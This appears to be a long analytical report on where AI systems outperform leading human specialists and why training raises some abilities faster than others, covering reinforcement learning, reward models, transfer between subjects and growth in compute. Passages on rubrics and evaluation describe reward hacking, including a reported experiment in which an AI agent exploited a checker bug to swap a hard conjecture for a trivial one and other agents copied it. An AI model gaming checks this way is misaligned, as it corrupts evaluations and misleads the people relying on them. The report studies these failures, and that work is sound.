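In literature, skilled readers can compare texts without knowing who wrote them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares AI models with writers who have graduate training. Both imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts clearly preferred the AI's imitation of the style and moderately preferred the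 quality of its writing.

The human writers in this study were highly trained, but they weren't the 50 authors being imitated, and imitating an author for a page is much easier than writing an original novel. Music and painting lack even this kind of evidence at the top level. Sales and prizes reflect fame as well as quality, and listeners may fail to tell an AI song from a human one only because both are ordinary.

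### Physical skills

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flew with its own camera and onboard computer. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. The pilots were about the best opponents available, and finishing times determined the winner, but Swift had trained for one particular course, in an indoor hall with steady light.

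No similar contest exists between robots and the best surgeons, plumbers, dancers or nurses. Most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive work, so a system could meet them without any physical skill. Physical skill still matters in disciplines such as chemistry and archaeology, where people have to handle materials to get new evidence.

### Coverage by discipline

The table sorts the results into tasks where AI has beaten leading specialists, tasks where it matches or trails skilled people, and tasks that lack a good comparison with the best people. It also marks results that AI and people produced together.

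| Discipline | AI ahead of leading specialists | AI level with skilled people or behind | No good comparison with the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Chess, Go | None at the top level | None needed |
| Mathematics | Some long-open problems, by unreleased models or with expert help | Making very long proofs readable | Choosing questions, building theories |
| Theoretical computer science | Some long-open problems, by unreleased models | Not tested | Choosing questions |
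| Cryptography | Finding a flaw in HAWK, with one researcher | Not tested | Designing secure schemes |
| Physics | Cost of day-long calculations | Accuracy of the same calculations | New theories, experiments |
| Biology | Predicting protein structures | Not tested | Running a laboratory |
| Medicine | None shown for AI alone | Reading mammograms, where AI and radiologists together beat pairs of radiologists | Diagnosis and care of whole patients |
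| History | Solving old ciphers, with human users | Not tested | Weighing and interpreting sources |
| Software | Speed on many tasks | Changes that a maintainer would accept | Designing large systems |
| Office and research work | None shown | Epoch AI's own tasks | Management, negotiation |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | None shown | ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzles too hard for most people |
| Law | None shown | Some document tasks ahead, others behind, in 2025 | Advocacy, advice |
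| Social science | Persuasion | Predicting survey experiments | Designing studies, explaining social change |
| Philosophy | None shown | Scoring arguments | Original philosophy |
| Literature and the arts | None shown | Short imitations, ahead of trained writers only after special training | Novels, music, painting |
| Physical skills | Drone racing on a known course | Not tested | Surgery, skilled trades, dance |

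## Why training raises some abilities faster than others

By late 2026, AI's clearest victories over leading specialists were in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, where people or programs can check an answer conclusively. Training explains much of this. A model can practise a task millions of times if a computer can score each attempt quickly, cheaply and correctly, but few disciplines allow that. Progress in the other disciplines depends on how much practice on checkable problems helps there, and on whether developers can find good ways to score work that no program can check.

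### Learning from text, then from practice

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in passages of human writing. It gives every possible word a probability, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the right word. If a sentence about a peace congress continues with "Vienna", the penalty is 1.6 for a model that gave "Vienna" a 20% chance and 0.2 for one that gave it an 80% chance.

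By predicting trillions of words of text, a model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since following a proof helps it predict the next line. But at this stage the model is penalized only for failing to predict what people wrote, so it would gain nothing from being able to write better history than any historian.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to succeed at tasks. A program or a person scores the model's attempts, and an algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate how to succeed, so a model can find methods that people don't know. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way, by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, later training stages, which often consist of artificial practice tasks, have begun to match and overtake general text prediction in the computing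 power they use. A company's choice of practice tasks therefore increasingly affects what its models are good at.

### One theorem and one history essay

A checkable reward is a training signal that a program can compute reliably. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, and the developers use a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization:

1. The model writes eight different attempts at a proof.
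2. The proof checker gives each attempt a score r, which is 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Say that one attempt succeeds.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's by calculating A = (r − average) / standard deviation. Here the successful attempt gets about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4.
4. It adjusts the model so that the steps in the successful proof become likelier and the steps in the failed ones slightly less likely.
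5. It repeats the process with other theorems.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the theorem. Developers therefore need theorems that the model can prove only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. But they never need to know the proofs. The checker works just as well on a theorem that no mathematician has proved, so nothing in this loop limits the model to human ability.

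Now suppose the task is an essay on why the First World War began in 1914. The model can still write eight attempts and the algorithm can still compare their scores, but no program can tell which explanation is right. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. If it gives two essays scores of r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that a reader would prefer essay 1 is

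P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The reward model predicts what readers like, and readers may not know which essay is better history. One essay might make a correct and original argument in dull prose, while another relies on a vivid diplomatic letter that the model invented. A paid reader with ten minutes could easily prefer the essay with the letter. The reward model would learn to score such essays highly, and reinforcement learning would make invented letters more common. More practice wouldn't correct this, because random grading errors roughly cancel out over thousands of essays, but a consistent bias keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

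### Rubrics and AI graders

Developers can reduce the problem by giving an AI grader a rubric, a list of specific things to check. A rubric for the war essay might include whether the essay explains why war came in 1914 rather than 1912, and whether every quotation is genuine. A grader with access to an archive can check the quotations, so the reward for that part of the essay is close to checkable.

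The rest still depends on the grader's judgement and on what the rubric's writer thought to include. An essay that shows the question is badly framed could lose marks for not answering it, while a padded essay could satisfy every item. Training also magnifies flaws in grading that would hardly matter in ordinary use. If one essay in a thousand includes a phrase that earns full marks regardless of content, the average grade barely changes. But the algorithm makes the phrase more likely each time it appears, until most of the essays contain it, a result researchers call reward hacking.

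AI graders may also share the weaknesses of the models they grade. In Epoch AI's November test, models preferred their own work to better work by people. A grader with the same preference would train another model to repeat the grader's faults.

Grading ideas is harder still. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of older models on 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model proposed ideas until automated checks found one too incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. An idea needed only 15 points out of 100 for coherence. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce many different, passable ideas, but scientists need to know which ones would work.

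### The evaluation problem

The wider difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem, is that nobody knows how to build feedback that is fast and detailed, covers general intelligence and stays valid above the human level. A proof checker meets most of these conditions but covers only mathematics. An open-ended goal such as making scientific discoveries is much more general, but discoveries are rare, so a model would seldom get feedback. Developers could also have AI produce the tests, for example by rewarding one model for setting problems that another can barely solve. But it isn't clear how a finite set of such problems could measure general ability.

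Even exact checks can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof guarded against such tricks by comparing the proof's statement with the official one. A training run needs equally good protection on each of its millions of attempts.

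### How feedback differs between disciplines

The table compares disciplines by how quickly and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work succeeded. It describes typical work, but most disciplines contain some tasks that are much easier to check.

| Discipline | Source of feedback | Speed and cost | Reliability | Can a computer simulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Seconds, almost free | Exact | Completely |
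| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to hours, cheap | Nearly exact | Not needed |
| Programming | Automated tests | Seconds to hours, cheap | Good on function, weak on design | Mostly |
| Chemistry and biology | Laboratory experiments | Hours to years, often expensive | Good, with some noise | Some molecules, but not whole organisms |
| Medicine | Patients' health | Days to decades, expensive | Good in large trials | Poorly |
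| Economic policy | Later events | Years | Weak, since nobody sees the alternative | Crudely |
| Law | Rulings and other lawyers | Days to years | Moderate | Mock trials only |
| History | Specialists and new documents | Weeks to decades | Good on facts, weak on interpretation | No |
| Philosophy and the arts | Critics, colleagues, audiences | Days to generations | Disputed | No |

Some abilities can be tested much faster than others. A thousand computers running ten-second tests can score about three billion programs in a year, while a five-year drug trial produces one result. A good simulator would close much of this gap, because practice would require only computing time. But nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely for long, and no simulator can determine whether a historian's interpretation is right.

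Human writing also leaves out much of what people do when they work. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI lags in abilities that shape behaviour but leave few traces in text or benchmarks, such as noticing that a plan is failing. People publish the finished proof but rarely describe giving up on an earlier one.

Their evidence is the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% one. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, this ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. It is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. People's success therefore falls much more slowly than models' as tasks get longer, which Mineault and colleagues link to people's ability to notice and repair mistakes. The models' ratio hardly changed while their 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, which suggests that they make fewer errors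 but recover from them no better. However, human success would also appear to fall slowly if some participants lacked the right skills and failed even short tasks.

### Whether practice in one subject helps in others

Companies can't train models directly on every discipline, so it matters how far abilities transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, mid-2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not transfer to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in other fields than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

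Huan and colleagues then trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's solutions and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
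| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues confirmed that the reinforced copy's word probabilities stayed much closer to the original model's. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar difference in a small model trained to refute false mathematical statements. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school arithmetic from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%.

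Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforced copy, this ratio is about 80% on other reasoning tasks, but most of that comes from the planning test, where a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%. Without that test, the ratio would be about 15%. The rise of less than three points on healthcare questions is probably a better guide to how much mathematics practice helps in a distant field.

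Later studies found that transfer depends heavily on the subject being tested. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained each copy of a smaller model on 5,000 problems in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Practice in any of the four raised the model's mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Its score on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers rose by 77 points after practice on such problems, but by only 4 to 13 after practice on anything else. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics but few logic problems, so any practice in reasoning helped it use the mathematics it knew.

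Abilities can also interfere with one another. A copy trained on science and then mathematics fell from 38% to 25% on science questions. A copy trained in the opposite order reached 41%.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of what a model practises from the effect of how its answers are scored. They trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each:

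| Practice | Scoring | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved programming, and training on chat improved both. But training on questions with checkable answers brought the model only about halfway to the best result on open-ended requests. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many fields, did no better. Adding more checkable questions may therefore not be enough to make a model excellent at other work.

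These figures also cast doubt on the size of the mathematics gains that Yang and colleagues report. Their model started at about 40% on the test where Yin and colleagues measured 71.6%, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The open-ended scores also call for caution, because the AI judge that awarded them may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. However, the gap remained on a second test that discounted length and formatting.

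Larger models may transfer habits of work to new tasks better than they transfer knowledge. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an already capable programming model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points, and completed 5 of 20 projects that take hours, up from 1. The study concludes that the model had mainly learned how to finish work. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model that practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics also made better use of comments on its code, though its first attempts were no better.

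Persistence and the ability to take advice would help in almost any profession. But none of these experiments tested whether practice on checkable problems can make a model better than the best people in a field where answers are hard to check.

### Two formal models of unevenness

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines tasks as positions along a line. At scattered points the model knows the right answer, and in between it has to interpolate. Its expected squared error at position x, between known points a and b, is

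(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it reaches 0.5 in a 2-metre gap and 2 in an 8-metre gap. Users also encounter wide gaps more often than a simple average suggests. If 2-metre and 8-metre gaps alternate, the average gap is 5 metres. But a user at a random position has an 80% chance of being in an 8-metre gap, so the gap around the user averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of known points halves both gaps but leaves the 80% unchanged, so the model gets better everywhere without becoming more even.

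A model could still overtake people almost everywhere in this way. Suppose it beats the best human in any gap shorter than L. When known points fall at random with density λ, Gans's distribution of gaps implies that the share of tasks in longer gaps is

(1 + λL)e^(−λL)

The model leads on 26% of tasks at λL = 1 and on 99.7% after density doubles three times, though it is proportionally as uneven as before.

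This reassuring result assumes that new knowledge is spread evenly across fields, which is unlikely given the differences in feedback between them. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a fixed budget that developers divide among abilities. They prove that giving one ability a larger share lowers the guaranteed minimum gain for the others, unless practising it also improves them. Under a narrow training goal, a larger model would improve broadly but stay uneven. They propose training neglected abilities directly, but developers would still need a way to score them. The proof also assumes that training never makes any ability worse, although the interference between science and mathematics shows that it sometimes does.

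### Learning from experience

A system that could learn a new job by doing it would depend less on what its developers had chosen to train. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this ability. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours, and try to complete as many of 21 objectives as they can. Only the last games count toward the score. The models aren't retrained between games, so they have to carry lessons forward in notes and summaries.

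Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI models' scores stayed flat over 30 games, far below the 20 objectives an expert player completed. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, random play lost 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks. Even with a guide containing an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

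Within three months, newer models had begun to improve with more games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed 2 or 3 more. In the July tests, this difference had been zero or negative. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it so the test would measure broader skill.

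Leading models now play better on average than the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch's human trial, and they occasionally match the best of them. Much of this comes from starting stronger rather than from learning. A gain of 5 objectives from eight practice games is progress, but Epoch measured it in a single game with a clear score. A new lawyer or teacher has to learn from vaguer feedback over years.

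ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out solutions to the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzles. This is evidence against the idea that models can do only what they have practised.

### The abstraction barrier

Discovering the rules of a game is still much easier than inventing a concept such as force or energy. Genewein and colleagues discuss co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of a possible limit called the abstraction barrier. Systems trained on human writing inherit human concepts, and may be able to recombine them at superhuman speed without ever forming a fundamentally new one.

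*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) summarises Lerchner's argument that a physical process counts as a computation only when somebody decides which physical states stand for which symbols. On this account, physics alone doesn't settle that choice, so a "mapmaker", a living agent that interprets the system, has to make it. Lerchner concludes that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because discovering them requires an agent with experiences to connect symbols to the world.

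The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the account of computation is right. A program might sort measurements of stars into groups that no astronomer had thought of, and those groups might predict how the stars will change. Astronomers would then have a useful new concept, even if the program counted as computing only because people interpreted it.

Genewein and colleagues also imagine training a modern model on an equally vast amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That is plausible, but no person of that period could have done it either, because getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries of experiments, instruments and mathematics.

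Some researchers have tried smaller versions of this experiment. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text, then trained to explain observations that contradict the physics of the time. It scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. But *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-1900 correctly answered only 5.6% of questions about events before its cut-off date, and that its tuning used answers written by a modern model, which could have passed on later ideas. Either problem is enough to keep GPT-1900 from settling the question.

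Ordinary models can also recount a famous discovery without being able to recognise one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence with a new concept. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests it was remembering the history of science. However, the test covered only five cases, two of them invented, and the model was far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

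Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, discuss how Max Planck explained the light that hot objects emit in 1900. Classical physics implied that these objects should emit infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. High-frequency packets are then too large for the available heat to produce often, so the predicted energy is finite. Balani and Panda argue that Planck could neither deduce this from classical physics, which implied the opposite, nor generalise it from data. In their view, such a leap requires a system that suffers harmful physical consequences when it is wrong, and a trained model with fixed parameters suffers none.

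The history is less clear-cut, because data did guide Planck. He found a formula that fitted new measurements before he looked for an explanation. The claim about the consequences of failure also applies only to a model after training, since failure changes the model during reinforcement learning. Balani and Panda point out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations of gravity by a largely deductive route, which they see as a difficulty for any strict barrier. An idea that first came as a leap may also be reachable through ordinary reasoning.

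The mathematics AI systems produced in 2026 rules out the strongest version of the barrier. Claude's chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof was an original idea, and OpenAI's model found a new route to its result about solutions in fractions. But both results answered questions people had posed, in terms people had defined. Nobody has reported an AI system introducing a concept that reorganises a field, as the idea of energy packets reorganised physics.

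New concepts are also easiest to test in mathematics, because a model can define an object and immediately try to prove things about it. A new physical or biological concept has to agree with experiments, which take time. The barrier may therefore slow AI more in the empirical sciences than in mathematics. It would matter less for most professional work, since doctors, lawyers and engineers rarely need a concept that no one has had before.

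### Superiority where experts dispute the standard

In ethics, philosophy and the arts, experts disagree about what makes work good. A utilitarian judges an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, while a Kantian asks whether it treats people merely as means. If an AI system wrote the best defence of utilitarianism ever written, a Kantian might find it brilliant and still disagree with it.

On one view, general superiority is undefined in fields that lack an agreed standard, such as ethics and literature. A system can beat every philosopher at finding invalid steps in arguments, because the rules of logic define what counts as invalid. But whether it is "better at ethics" has no answer until someone chooses a standard, and philosophers have argued over that choice for centuries. In literature, a reader who values moral seriousness and one who values style may rank the same novels in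 opposite orders, and averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

The opposing view is that experts can rank work by considered judgement even if nobody can write down the standard. David Hume argued in 1757 that the shared verdict of experienced and unprejudiced critics sets the standard of taste. Philosophers often recognise that a paper is original and treats its opponents fairly even when they reject its conclusion. Such judges could compare pairs of anonymised works and say which is better.

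This could work even if individual judges are unreliable. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking the better work, a majority of 25 judges would be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But judges who trained at the same universities may share blind spots, in which case their errors would not be independent and adding more of these judges would not help.

Expert judgement seems able to establish superiority only in some cases. If utilitarians and Kantians both found an AI system's work in ethics more insightful than any philosopher's, their dispute about the right theory wouldn't affect the ranking, just as a system that leads in every field leads under any weighting of the fields. If utilitarians ranked the system first and Kantians ranked it tenth, there might be no fact about whether it was better overall. The size of a lead is even less certain.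 Critics may agree that one poem is better than another but be unable to say whether it is far better.

AI's skill at persuasion makes expert judgements of its arguments harder to trust. A system that can out-argue debate champions could win over a panel of philosophers with a bad argument, so the panel's approval would be weaker evidence of quality than its approval of a human colleague's work. The test's organisers could have a second, equally capable system write the strongest reply to each argument, and ask the judges to decide only after reading both. They would also need judges whose verdicts had never been used to train the model, because a model trained to please a panel might have learned only what that panel likes.

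## What more computing power, speed and copies add

Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, each as good as the original, whereas training another surgeon takes more than a decade. Some therefore argue that general superiority would soon follow human-level AI, even if no single system became cleverer than a person. On this argument, a million copies of a human-level system, running faster than people think and learning from each other's work, should outdo any human organisation. In Bostrom's terms, the group would be both a speed and a collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept much of this argument and think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones.

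Even their demanding test for ASI, outdoing about 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year, would take fewer than a million copies. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a program can run for all 8,760. If each copy were as good as an expert, about 46,000 copies could supply the labour at human speed, or 4,600 at ten times human speed. This calculation assumes that the work divides perfectly and that the copies' efforts add up.

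### The advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, and argue that all six grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Faster reading and writing |
| Processing speed | Reasoning faster, or along many lines at once | More of both, perhaps with diminishing returns |
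| Memory | Keeping far more text in working memory than a person can | Greater capacity and faster access |
| Moving between computers | Switching to a better machine or spreading over several | More and better machines to use |
| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing and restoring everything a system has learned | More copies, but not better ones |
| Sharing experience | Training every copy on what one copy did | More experience to share |

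People have no equivalent of the last advantage. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each handle a different legal case. For each copy, an algorithm can calculate gᵢ, the adjustment to the model's numbers that would have improved its result. It then averages the adjustments and applies them to every copy:

new numbers = old numbers + (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Every copy has now learned from 1,000 cases, while a lawyer can pass on experience only by talking, writing or demonstrating.

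This works only if someone can score the result of each case, which is often the hard part. Records of another agent's work can also mislead a learner. For example, a doctor may have avoided a drug because the patient mentioned an allergy that was never recorded in the file. A model trained on the file would lack that reason and might learn to withhold the drug from patients who need it.

Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue machines could in principle use less energy. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this limit may never need to. AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

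### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the calculations, the effect is the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors:

1. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as a year earlier.
2. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on AI hardware each year.
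3. Algorithms need about a third as much computing to reach the same performance, which multiplies effective compute by 3.

A company that spent $100 million on chips last year and $250 million this year would get 2.5 × 1.5, or 3.75 times, as much computing power. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

times as much. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. If the trend lasted ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion, so for every copy of a model that companies can run today, they could run more copies than there are people.

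The hardware factor is the most certain, since computing power per dollar has improved at about this rate for six decades. The algorithm factor is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in it, many of which companies keep secret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the computing needed halves every six to eight months, an improvement of about 2.8 to 4 times a year.

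Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's estimate is for training a model, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running one. It tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score. It uses models that anyone can download and host, because competition among hosts should keep prices close to costs. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, the improvement is about threefold a year. The remaining estimate is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

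Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year, which would raise the total yearly multiplier from 11.25 to 22.5. Over ten years, that difference would compound to a factor of about 1,000.

### A check against current figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, confirms the hardware factor almost exactly, at 1.49 times a year. It also reports that the total computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5 times a year. That figure already includes the gain in computing power per dollar, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count the gain twice. Dividing it by 1.5 suggests that spending on chips is growing by only about 1.7 times a year.

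Training runs have grown faster. The computing used to train leading language models has risen 5 times a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5 times. With algorithms improving 3 times a year, these figures imply two different rates of growth in effective compute:

| Use of computing power | Hardware growth per year | With better algorithms | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new AI chips | 2.5 | 7.5 | 560 million |
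| Largest training runs | 5 | 15 | 580 billion |

The number of copies depends mainly on the total supply of chips, so the first row is the better guide to the size of a future AI workforce, though even that figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 4 million in a decade. The resulting workforce would still be enormous, but more than 2,000 times smaller than Genewein and colleagues' estimate implies.

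More effective compute doesn't bring proportionally more ability. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Companies have multiplied their resources every year to achieve this roughly constant gain. With the illustrative slope of 0.1 used earlier, 14 points would take a model from 50% to 80% on a suitable test. The index's units are too arbitrary to show whether this progress is slow.

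### What could end the trend

Money is the most predictable limit. If a training run costs $1 billion now and the price multiplies by 3.5 each year, it would cost $150 billion in four years and more than $22 trillion in eight, which is most of the annual output of the United States. The largest training runs also can't keep doubling their share of the supply of new chips every year. If they started at 1% of the supply, they would need all of it in under seven years.

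According to the Longterm Wiki, chip supply is limited more by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the fast memory itself than by production of silicon wafers. A gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The largest known site in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1.5 million, so the record would grow to about two and a half times its size in fourteen months.

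Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than computing power. The Longterm Wiki gives a projection that it will grow by 15% a year to reach 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Computing power can't keep growing by 150% a year on that supply unless chips become far more efficient or AI takes over most of the electricity that data centres now use for other things.

Developers could also run out of good human writing to train AI on. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this fairly smoothly by training on records of what AI systems do in simulations and in the real world. Their view is more plausible for programming and mathematics than for history or medicine.

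Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Even if spending stopped growing now, hardware and algorithms would still improve, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", because work that only a few companies can now afford would become a cheap commodity. However, the estimate covers only work that AI can already do. More capable models may need much more computing for each task, and companies may use much of their extra capacity for research rather than to run more copies.

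### When more attempts help

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an AI mathematician has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 63% in 100 attempts and 99.996% in 1,000. A company with enough computing power could therefore turn a very unreliable AI mathematician into a very reliable one, if it can identify the successful attempt.

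In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the correct answers. In other fields, the result depends heavily on how well the answers are checked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts will produce about 10 successes and 990 failures. A reviewer who recognises every success but also accepts 1% of the failures will approve about 20 answers, half of them wrong. If the reviewer accepts 10% of the failures, only about 9% of the approved answers will be right. A reviewer who cannot judge the answers at all would have to pick one at random, with a 1% chance of success.

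The attempts must also be independent, and those of identical copies often aren't. If a model can always prove one of 100 theorems and never the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but a thousand attempts at each theorem would still prove only that one. Real tasks fall between this extreme and full independence. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and running more copies of it in the same way would be unlikely to solve them.

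### Work that copies can't divide

Some work has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a job is sequential and n copies share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with several processors. For a job that takes one worker 100 days, 10 of which can't be divided, ten copies would finish in 19 days and a thousand in just over 10. No number of copies could finish it in less than 10 days, so copies can never make the job more than ten times faster.

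Faster copies can do better than more copies here, because they also shorten sequential steps that consist of thinking. But they don't shorten the wait for cells to grow. In August 2026 Anthropic tested Claude on designing binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* states that designing a new binder has historically taken months of computation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, some of Claude's best designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result. But laboratory tests still take weeks, whatever software the designer uses. If a project involves twelve weeks of design and three of testing, cutting the design time to zero makes the project only five times faster.

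A laboratory can test many designs at once, so AI could still greatly increase the number of new binders each year without shortening the wait for any one of them. Clinical trials take even longer. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's work in biology, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI can't speed them up.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Work that divides well in theory can still go badly if the workers have to keep one another informed. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1 pair for two agents, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) counted the messages that AI programming agents sent one another and found an average of 6.1 per run with two agents and 71.3 with eight, almost twelve times as many. Most of the increase came from an opening round in which the agents made contact with one another.

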